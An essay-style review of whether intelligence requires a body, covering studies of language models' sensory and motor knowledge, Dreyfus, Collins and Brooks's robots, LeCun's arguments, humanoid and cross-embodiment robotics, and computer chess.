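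GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time for compass directions, compared with 13% for random guessing among the eight. For colours it was right 23% of the time, while a random guess among the 367 names would almost always be wrong. The colour scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The much smaller GPT-2 models did little better than chance on directions.

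GPT-3 could have memorised some of this, because many web pages list colour codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds, so that every label was wrong but the relations between labels stayed the same. A person lost in the woods who is told that east is north will conclude that west is south, and GPT-3 did something similar. It scored 29% on rotated directions and 21% on rotated colours, but only 8% and 11% when the labels were random, so it was evidently using the relations between the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss such relations as a possible route to grounding, since "left" is defined relative to "right". This is easier to accept for directions than for colours, because red seems to be more than its place among the other colours.

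In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran nearly 40,000 place names through each model and recorded the numbers it computed internally. They fitted a simple formula to convert these numbers into latitude and longitude for some of the places, then tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the largest model scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. A similar formula for the years in which historical figures died scored 0.84.

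Even if Llama-2 represented only which country each place was in, the formula could have produced the map by learning the countries' locations from the examples. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when they fitted the formula. On a measure of error where random guessing scores 50%, the error for places in those countries rose from 7% to 16%. The formula usually put them in the right direction but not in the right position. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model has its own map, in coordinates that the formula must learn to translate.

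Geography is also a fairly easy test, because people learn where most cities are from books and maps. Someone who has never been to Cairo can still know that it is south of Istanbul.

Adding images to a language model seemed to make little difference to how well it handled text. Chalmers points out that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, typically had equal or very similar scores on tests such as law school exams. He calls the boost "surprisingly small". But law exams hardly require sight, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a text-only model is missing something about the senses.

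### Ratings of sight, smell and movement

A more direct test is to ask models about the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 English words, using two large sets of human ratings:

- **The Glasgow Norms** contain ratings from 829 people. The researchers used seven features that do not ask about a particular sense or movement, including how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine a thing is.
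- **The Lancaster Norms** contain ratings from 3,500 people, who judged how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The six senses include sensations from inside the body.

The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the human raters, with one change. When asked how much they experienced a flower by smelling it, the models replied that they had no biological body, so the researchers instead asked how much *human beings* experience it that way. The study tests whether models can accurately describe human experience, not whether they have such experience themselves.

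People disagree about such ratings too, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Each total is the number of features multiplied by four, the number of models.

| Kind of feature | Example | Model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other |
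|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience it by smell? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do people experience it using the torso? | 2 of 20 |

Of the four models, GPT-4 had all six successes on sensory and motor features, so the averages hide a large difference between them.

Xu and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to look at features in combination. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. OpenAI's two models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the non-sensory features, and far less well on movement. Google's two models did equally badly on the senses and movement. By this measure, only OpenAI's models show the full decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features.

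GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on features that correlate with sight in the human ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. How strongly a feature correlates with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Images may well have helped, but the companies have not published enough about the training to rule out other differences between the models.

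Movement could be difficult to learn about from text for two reasons. People may seldom write about it, since hardly anyone mentions which muscles they use to sit down, or understanding it may depend on bodily experience that text cannot convey. Only the second reason would limit what can be learned from text in principle.

All four models date from 2023 and are several generations old. The researchers also tested the newer DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as GPT-4.

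### What newer models can do

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One experiment used human ratings of 751 nouns on 14 features. The six models with the best overall results had correlations with people of 0.84 to 0.89 on sensory features such as colour and taste, but only 0.12 to 0.58 on self-motion, the one motor feature. Within a model family, larger models did much better on the sensory features but not reliably better on self-motion.

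Those six models also take images, so their results do not show what text alone can do. But Qwen3 8B, a small model that takes only text, scored 0.81 on the sensory features, so a model can rate them well without images. A version of the same size that also takes images scored 0.30, but the two versions differ in other ways, so the gap does not show that images lower the score.

The clearest evidence about text comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. This team mainly studied Llama 3 70B in its basic form, before any training on human feedback, so it had only ever learned to predict text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 examples to follow, it was right 89% of the time. The researchers then took the model's internal representations of the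 things described and compared them with several kinds of human data:

- **Categories.** The representations placed about 91% of things in the same category as people did, such as animals or food.
- **Scales.** They predicted how people rank things on particular scales, such as animals by speed. The typical correlation was 0.82 across 52 scales.
- **Odd one out.** Other people had looked at three pictures and chosen the one that did not belong. The representations predicted 52% of these choices. Random guessing would get 33%, and because people disagree, the best possible score was about 68%.
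- **Brain activity.** They helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the things, including activity in areas that process vision.

A model without any visual input could predict responses to pictures. It fell short most on colour, followed by texture and shape. The researchers compare this with people blind from birth, who also differ most from sighted people in what they know about colour. They suggest that text may be an inefficient way to learn about these properties, or may not contain the information at all.

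### Knowing about the senses and using that knowledge

Because people do not normally think about a word by giving it scores, Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", someone might mention a painting, which is something to look at, or awe, which is an emotion. Another language model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensing and acting, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. For each noun, the researchers compared the models' mix of answers with people's mix from an earlier study.

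The highest correlation between any model and people was about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned sensing and acting about as often as people, but for different nouns. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

Part of this gap could come from translation, because the original study used German words and the models received English ones. But a second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result, with 0.36 for the best model and 0.91 between people. For concrete nouns in that experiment, the best model reached 0.53, still well below human agreement.

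The models seem to contain the relevant information but not use it as people do. In two small models, the researchers found internal features that correlated with most of the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened a feature connected with social life, the share of social answers rose by about 15 percentage points. The models may also respond to a request for associations as if it were a request for a good definition, since developers train chatbots to give helpful answers.

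This is evidence that language models do not think about abstract words as humans do. It is much weaker evidence that they lack intelligence, because someone who thinks of "law" when they hear "justice" is no less capable than someone who thinks of anger.

Training can also change how models represent the senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It matched people poorly at first, with a correlation of −0.08 for sight, even though it can take images, so image input is evidently not enough to ensure a good match. The researchers then trained it further on human ratings for some words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. Its score on representational similarity analysis rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

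Some of what the model had learned carried over to other tasks. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised its English score to 0.58 and also improved its results on movement. But when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about sensory features instead, it hardly got better at giving ratings. The training may therefore have taught the model more about filling in a questionnaire than about the senses in general.

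Even so, the result bears on why language models have difficulty with movement. The ratings are numbers that people wrote down, and the model had no body. If written numbers can close much of the gap, then the difficulty arises at least partly because ordinary text leaves out information that text could carry.

### The objection from borrowed experience

These results share a weakness as evidence that intelligence does not require a body. The people who wrote the training text had bodies, and they described what they saw, tasted and felt. When a model correctly rates how strongly people experience pasta through taste, it may be relying on those descriptions. According to Xu and colleagues, some researchers argue that language can act as a surrogate "body" for these models. Chalmers similarly thinks that a community of speakers can connect a thinker to things it has never perceived.

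The objection is right that success with human text cannot show that no body was ever needed. But it also implies that a system that can draw on other people's experience does not need a body of its own, which many critics of language models deny.

People also learn about things they haven't sensed from other people's descriptions, but they can relate those descriptions to their own experience. Someone who has never eaten a durian can compare a description of it with fruit they have tasted, while a text-only model can compare it only with other descriptions.

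The objection applies to more than colours and tastes. Text contains examples of how people plan, argue and solve puzzles, and people may have developed some of those methods by handling physical things. If a language model reasons well because it learned these methods from text, its success does not show that reasoning could have arisen without bodies.

To test whether intelligence needs a body or recorded human experience, researchers would have to train a network without human records. They could train one network only on material that no perceiving creature had written, such as the output of randomly generated programs and puzzles in artificial worlds with arbitrary rules, and a second network of the same size on an equal amount of human text. Both would then have to solve many kinds of problems in artificial worlds that were new to them. If the first network did about as well as the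 second, this would be good evidence that intelligence needs neither a body nor recorded human experience. The first network would still depend on humans for its design, but that is a much weaker dependence than learning from human text. Programs have already learned chess and Go without human games, but each is good at very few things.

If the first network failed, the reason would be less clear, because human text contains much besides descriptions of perception, such as proofs and explanations. Researchers could help separate their effects by training a third network on human text with descriptions of sights, sounds, textures and movements removed. If it reasoned as well as the network trained on the full text, the descriptions of bodily experience were probably not what mattered. The editing would be difficult because people also use bodily words for abstract things, as when they *grasp*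 an idea or *see* a point.

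## Do intelligent machines need bodies, and of what shape?

Engineers have tried to build intelligent machines with and without bodies. The mathematician Alan Turing considered both approaches in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed a test in which a machine takes the place of one of the hidden players in a game, and an interrogator tries to work out who is who by exchanging typed messages with them. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in "artificial flesh". He did not want to penalise it for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

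Turing suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and then teaching it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he wasn't worried, because Helen Keller had shown that a pupil can learn as long as she and her teacher can communicate. But Keller could feel and move. Turing also guessed that people use most of their brain's storage for visual memories, and that a machine could play his imitation game with about a billion binary digits of storage, at least against a blind man. The text-only Llama 3 70B needs about a thousand times as much.

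Alan Turing saw two ways to begin building intelligent machines. Engineers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought they should try both.

### Dreyfus's argument from skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the abstract approach would fail. He first argued this in a 1967 article, *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent*, and developed the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

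Dreyfus began with perception. A person's grasp of the whole can affect how the parts seem, and people don't usually recognise things by checking off a list of features. A hazy film on an apple looks like moisture to someone who thinks the apple is fresh, and like dust to someone who thinks it is wax. A person who sips milk while expecting water tastes neither at first. Listeners hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds, depending on what they expect the speaker to mean.

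Programs of the time, by contrast, started with separate facts and rules for combining them, both supplied by programmers, so they also needed rules to determine which facts mattered. A knife means one thing in a kitchen, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. But to recognise a kitchen, a program had to pick out the relevant facts about the room, which required a broader context, and so on without end.

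According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because they are always in a situation that their needs and bodily skills have already organised. Someone who can recognise a rough surface by hand can also recognise it with a foot, without a list of the features the two sensations share. Dreyfus also described how a person might learn a skill without calculating. She waves her arm about, happens to touch something she wants, and repeats the movement.

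This is a good description of human perception and a good objection to programs built from separate facts and rules. But it does not show that only a body can solve the problem. A system might learn from examples which details matter in which contexts. Language models already do this with ambiguous words such as "bat". Dreyfus left open whether a computer could become intelligent by learning as a child does, though he suspected that such learning would require the same human abilities.

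His account of skill also resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Engineers have used this method to teach legged robots to walk, with most of the training done in simulation. The robots have bodies, but a digital computer can evidently acquire a bodily skill without a programmer working out every movement.

*Mind Over Machine* presents a narrower version of Dreyfus's view, that human-like intelligence requires a body and a society more or less like ours. Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, suggests that Dreyfus sometimes slid from this claim to one about all intelligence.

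### Collins's reply

The sociologist Harry Collins agreed that the computers of the time would fail, but thought their lack of a society mattered more than their lack of a body. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), he accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three faults in his theory, one being that Dreyfus confused what a community needs with what each of its members needs.

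Collins (2016) concludes in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* that language is at least as important as bodily practice for understanding the world, and often more so. Collins imagines that lions have a language, in which they would probably talk a lot about ripping up zebras. The language would not exist in that form if lions had different bodies, but a lion that had never touched a zebra could still learn to speak it by talking to other lions.

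Guo describes how the AI researcher Douglas Lenat challenged Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks had written about. She was blind from birth and could hardly use her limbs, but she spoke fluently and knew a great deal. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with an inside and an outside, and that she could move and have feelings. This is true, but it requires much less of a body than driving, dancing or playing ping-pong does.

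Collins also tested how far talk can replace practice. He found that colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision in conversations about colour. After years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered technical questions about their field. Jim Giles's *Sociologist fools physics judges* (2006) reports that nine specialists compared his answers with a physicist's. Seven could not tell them apart, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

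Guo objects that everyone in these tests already had a mature mind and a long history of moving and perceiving. A proper test would require raising a child who could perceive nothing but conversation, which would be unethical. Language models come closer to such a test because they have learned to converse without a body, though from far more words than any child hears.

In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2007), Collins predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless someone found a way to embed it in "lived social life". He doubted such a machine would need more than a minimal body. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

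Collins could answer that five minutes is too short, or that training on so much human writing embeds a machine in social life. The second answer would give up part of his claim, because a model trained on a record of social life has not taken part in it. He seems to have been right about the body but wrong, or at least unclear, about how much social life a machine needs.

Some roboticists reject language as a test of intelligence. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) calls language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and says that skill with language does not make a machine intelligent. Its title alludes to Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990).

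### A robot that collected drink cans

In the 1980s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brooks gave his robots sensors and motors but did not teach them English. Most mobile robots of the time used their sensors to build an internal model of the room, planned a route through the model, and only then moved. This was slow, and the model could be out of date before the robot finished planning.

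In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks proposed a control system made of layers that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. The next makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places to explore. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower layers keep running, so the robot still avoids walls if the exploring layer fails.

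One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory. Jonathan Connell, a student of Brooks, built its control system. It worked roughly like this:

1. Herbert follows walls and goes through doorways while another part of the system steers it away from obstacles.
2. When its laser scanner detects something shaped like a table, Herbert drives closer.
3. Near the table, the scanner is more likely to detect something shaped like a can. Herbert turns to face the can and stops.
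4. The arm receives no message about a can. It starts to reach because the wheels have stopped, and it searches with sensors on the hand.
5. When anything breaks an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closes.
6. The closed hand triggers the arm to pull back, and Herbert takes the can to where it started.

Herbert kept no record of anything for more than three seconds. If someone put a can in its hand, it carried the can away as if it had found it, because no part of the system had a plan that this could disrupt. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Dreyfus had already described a group at the Stanford Research Institute who made a similar argument, that the world itself is the most efficient store of information about the world.

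Herbert performed the parts of its job many times, but Brooks reported only one run in which it did the whole job. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he asked how many layers engineers could add before the interactions became too complex, and whether such a system could learn. Each new layer can interfere with all the others, so the number of possible pairwise interactions rises from 15 with six layers to 190 with 20. People also had to design the layers by hand.

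Some tasks also require information that the robot cannot currently sense. Herbert could not remember which rooms it had already cleared, and no sensor could have supplied this information. David Kirsh argued in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that much of what people do depends on information of this kind, so a system without internal representations would not get far beyond what insects can do.

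The approach worked well for simple jobs, and a company Brooks co-founded later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. In the 1990s his group also built Cog, a robot with a human-like head, arms and torso, hoping it would learn from people somewhat as an infant does. Cog never came close to a young child's abilities. Because evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than reasoning, Brooks had expected reasoning to be fairly easy once a machine could perceive and move well, but machines became good at reasoning before they could clear a table.

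### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack sensory data. He accepts that they are useful but does not think they will lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun spent 12 years running Meta's AI research, then left to found a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion.

LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each fibre carries one byte a second, the two nerves together carry 2 megabytes a second:

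16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or about half as much. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 200,000 years to finish it.

The rate is uncertain. On a podcast in March 2024, LeCun used 20 megabytes a second, which makes the child's total ten times larger. The lower figure fits better with *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), in which Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from guinea pig recordings that a human eye sends about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a second.

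A bigger problem is that the number of bytes received does not measure the information gained. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing, because each moment is nearly the same as the one before. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" takes up 30 bytes. The eyes deliver that much in 15 millionths of a second, but no amount of looking at Paris would reveal that it is the capital. Text can also leave out things that are obvious to anyone with eyes, so the comparison does not show that text is better either.

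Blind children provide a rough test of whether learning to think depends mainly on the amount of sensory data. The two auditory nerves have about 60,000 fibres between them. In *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (2020), Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimate that about 230,000 fibres carry touch from the skin. At one byte per fibre per second, hearing and touch deliver about 1.7 × 10¹³ bytes by the age of four, roughly a seventh of what sight delivers. Yet blind children learn to talk, reason and understand a great deal about how things look. If the number of bytes were what mattered, a child blind from birth should be far behind in learning to think, so what the data contain and what a child can do with them must matter more than the total.

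### World models

AMI is developing "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. A robot with a good world model could simulate several movements and perform only the best one.

Mahmoud Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, built an example at Meta, described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Their network turns video into a more abstract representation and learns to predict the representation of parts the researchers have hidden. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on unneeded details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. They trained the network on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of video from a robot arm together with the arm's movements.

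To move an object, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcome of many possible movements, chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, makes part of that movement, and plans again. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in about 65% to 80% of attempts.

This supports LeCun's view that video is useful for learning about the physical world. But it does not show that a machine needs a body to develop intelligence, because nearly all the training consisted of watching video, much of which a stationary camera could have recorded.

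Animals may need to move themselves, not just watch, to learn some skills. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except when they were placed in pairs in a carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other around with it, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to reach for an approaching surface with their paws and to avoid an apparent drop. The others caught up within days once they could move freely. The experiment tested only skills for guiding a body, not reasoning.

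### A machine that monitors itself

LeCun's proposal is about the outside world, but Akila Kadambi and colleagues argued in *Neuron* in 2026 that AI also needs something like the body's awareness of its own condition. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* explains their distinction between *external embodiment* (interaction with the physical world) and *internal embodiment* (continuous monitoring of states such as tiredness, uncertainty and need).

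Researchers showed several leading models an image of a few dots arranged to suggest a moving person. Some models failed to recognise a human figure, and one described a constellation of stars. When the researchers turned the image by 20 degrees, even the best models did badly. UCLA Health attributes people's success at such tests to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also says that newborns, who have very little experience of moving about, can pass them. In *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby* (2008), Francesca Simion and colleagues found that two-day-old babies preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random. These babies had presumably never seen a hen, so an inborn sensitivity to certain kinds of motion explains the result better than bodily experience does. The models were also tested on a still image, which lacks the motion that makes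 such figures easy to see.

The proposal does not depend on this test. Kadambi and colleagues want AI systems to have persistent internal signals that track uncertainty, confidence, processing load and the like, and that affect how the systems behave. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says that without internal penalties a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident mistakes.

Large language models can already estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, as Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). But an estimate for one answer is different from a lasting state that makes a system more careful after a run of mistakes. Such a state might well be useful, though it is unlikely to be a complete solution, since people have a full set of bodily signals and are often overconfident anyway.

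The signals could also be ordinary software. UCLA Health says they would not have to copy human biology. So even if Kadambi and colleagues are right, a machine might need only a substitute for one of the body's jobs, rather than a body that has to keep itself alive.

### What machines can do without bodies

If intelligence required a physical body, machines without one should get stuck on difficult and unfamiliar problems. One test is FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest tier is at research level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of this tier when the tier was released in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

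Chalmers thought that a being without senses could do mathematics, so mathematics may be the subject where a body matters least. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is more like exploring an unfamiliar place. The player enters small game-like worlds without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what changes. People can solve all of these worlds, but the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

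The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which allows a fair comparison between models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The difference shows how much a result can depend on the tools around a model.

Astra's success in these worlds is strong evidence against the claim that an intelligent system needs a physical body of its own, although Astra, too, learned from people who had bodies. It is not evidence against the claim that intelligence needs an input-output loop, because Astra acts in these worlds and receives feedback from them.

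A model can also control a body it has had little or no preparation for. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small wheeled robot with a camera. They say the model had no training with robots or simulated worlds, though OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this. The model's task was to find a toy penguin and touch it. After each picture, it could make the robot go forward, reverse or turn.

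The robot succeeded in four of five trials. In the other, it got stuck against a table leg, which it couldn't detect because it had no sense of touch. When the robot drove so far forward that the toy penguin went out of view, the model inferred that the toy was now to the left and turned that way. It then turned too little, saw a different penguin in the distance and drove toward that one.

Spinelli and Martins also asked the model to knock the penguin over, and it fully succeeded in two of five trials. In one trial, it made the robot hit the toy, back up to check, and hit it again because it was still standing. Ten trials with one model is a small sample, and the robot's own software handled the motors. But the model had evidently learned enough about space from text and images to be useful in its first body.

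Housework is harder. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, though it sometimes failed with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the winning system scored only about 26% on 50 long household tasks in simulation, including credit for partly finished tasks. These results are about a year old and the field moves quickly, but nobody has reported a household robot that performs as well at chores as Astra does at mathematics.

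### Which forecasts failed?

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in the 1960s that a flexible artificial "central nervous system" would be feasible long before flexible sensing, handling and movement. Dreyfus, who quotes this prediction, asked what would happen if the work of the nervous system depended on the body. On the evidence so far, Simon was right about the order, though far too optimistic about the speed.

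| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1972: further progress towards a machine that types out speech is unlikely | Wrong. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported a system that made about as many errors as professional transcribers on recorded phone calls |
| Dreyfus, 1972: computers cannot translate ordinary language in context | Wrong. Language models do this routinely, though they still make mistakes |
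| Dreyfus, 1972: the outlook for a robot arm that plays ping-pong is "not very promising" | Wrong. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the advanced players |
| LeCun, 2022: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots soon answered the question correctly |

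The ping-pong forecast drew immediate criticism, and Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the suggestion that a computer could not move an arm fast enough. Dreyfus was writing about machines that followed explicit rules, whereas the systems that proved him wrong mostly learned from examples. That excuses his prediction about rule-following programs, but the claim that recognising speech requires a body is still wrong, because the speech systems had none.

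LeCun made a similar mistake in believing that no text explained what happens to an object on a moving table because it was too obvious to write down. A model can infer the answer by combining many sentences about tables, trays and carts. Later models could have read the answer in online discussions of his example, but they can also handle new variations. His broader claim, that text alone is a poor way to learn physical skills, has held up better.

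### The case for a human shape

Even if a machine can be intelligent without a body, it needs one to do physical work such as carrying laundry upstairs. Companies such as Tesla and Figure are giving their robots a human shape for two main reasons. First, people built their homes, stairs and tools for human bodies, so a robot of the same shape should be able to use them as they are. Second, there is little training data from robots doing housework, but there are countless videos of people doing it, and a robot with human proportions should be able to copy their movements more easily.

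Both reasons show that a human shape may be useful in places people have arranged for themselves, not that intelligence needs one. The first reason is also weaker than it seems. A wheelchair user can live and work in any building with ramps and lifts, so a robot on wheels could too. A machine can also do a person's task in a different way, as a dishwasher does when it cleans dishes without arms.

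Brooks, who has built humanoid robots, criticised the plan in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He doubts that robots can learn human dexterity from videos, mainly because videos do not record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a person took a match from a box and lit it. After the experimenters numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see and move her hands. A video of the first attempt would show where her fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip. Brooks adds that engineers do not yet have a good way to record touch.

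Brooks's other objection is that large walking robots are dangerous when they fall. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy and gives its centre of mass twice as far to fall, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor would release about 620 joules if it fell flat, while a half-size version would release about 39. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

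He predicts that within 15 years, many robots still called "humanoid" will have wheels, different numbers of arms, and sensors in places where people have none.

### One model in many bodies

Robots can learn skills from robots with a different shape, which suggests that skills don't depend closely on the shape of the body. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, most of them arms, and trained a large vision-language-action model on a mixture of this data. On one of Google's robots, the model succeeded 76% of the time at skills that appeared in another robot's data but not in that robot's own. A similar model trained without the other robots' data succeeded 27% of the time. The first model's score fell sharply when the data containing those skills was removed, so the robot had learned them from one with a different arm.

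Transfer between robots is limited when their bodies differ more. In *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (2024), Ria Doshi and colleagues trained one network to control robot arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and a small drone. It did about as well as networks trained for each robot separately. Little of what a network learns about moving an arm applies to flying a drone, and the researchers did not find a clear benefit from training on the extra bodies. The network may have learned several skills side by side without using one to improve another.

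Google DeepMind reported better results for robots that do similar jobs in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Its researchers taught a model some tasks only on a pair of table-mounted arms, and the model could then perform them on a different pair of arms and on a humanoid robot without further training for those tasks.

Researchers have also begun to transfer skills from people to robots. In *EgoMimic* (2024), Simar Kareer and colleagues recorded people's hands with camera glasses and trained a two-armed robot on both these recordings and its own. On the task they examined, an extra hour of human recordings improved the robot more than an extra hour of robot recordings did. The robot had grippers instead of hands, so the researchers had to adjust for differences in movement and appearance.

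*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), by a team that included Physical Intelligence researchers, found that a model learns much more from human video when it has already trained on many different robots and places. Human video hardly helped a model with little of this training. With more of it, human video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings, such as a new rule for sorting eggs. The better-trained model also represented human and robot movements more similarly, although the researchers had not trained it to match them.

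This weakens one argument for humanoids, since a robot with two simple grippers can learn from human video too. It does not answer Brooks's objection about touch, because sorting eggs into the right cartons mostly requires knowing where each egg goes, and the robot could already pick one up. To test Brooks's prediction, researchers would need a task such as lighting a match, in which the fingers have to respond to forces that cameras can't detect.

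## Do capable machines solve problems as people do?

A machine that does research mathematics without a body might still have to think like a person to do it. Correct answers alone can't settle this, because the question is about procedure, or what David Marr called the algorithmic level. But in a few areas researchers can compare a machine's method with a person's in some detail, and they have done so longest in chess.

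### Chess by search

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. The best players mostly considered better moves from the start. They did not examine many more possibilities than the others or look much further ahead.

Some early programmers tried to make computers play chess as people do, by considering only a few promising moves. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves by each side means following 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. In 1957, Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote a program that considered only the seven most plausible moves at each step, which cut the number to 7⁴, or 2,401. But the program could never find the best move if it was not among the seven. Strong players rarely overlook the best move, but they could not describe how they choose in enough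 detail for anyone to program it.

In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University stopped making their chess program select which moves to examine. The new version examined every legal move to a fixed depth, and it was simpler and easier to improve. IBM's Deep Blue took this approach much further. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* attributes its 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov, by one point over six games, mainly to brute force. Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Kasparov can hardly have considered more than a few hundred in that time, so losing by only one point may have been more impressive than Deep Blue's win.

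Deep Blue still relied on chess knowledge that expert programmers had written into it, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. It judged positions largely by human standards but searched through them in a way no human could. This shows that world-class chess does not require a human procedure, though chess is only one narrow task.

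### What AlphaZero learned without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which first appeared in 2017, started with only the rules of the game. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates how promising each possible move is and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to choose which lines of play to explore. The network's parameters are random at first, so the system plays badly. As it plays against itself, training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will select and who will win. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

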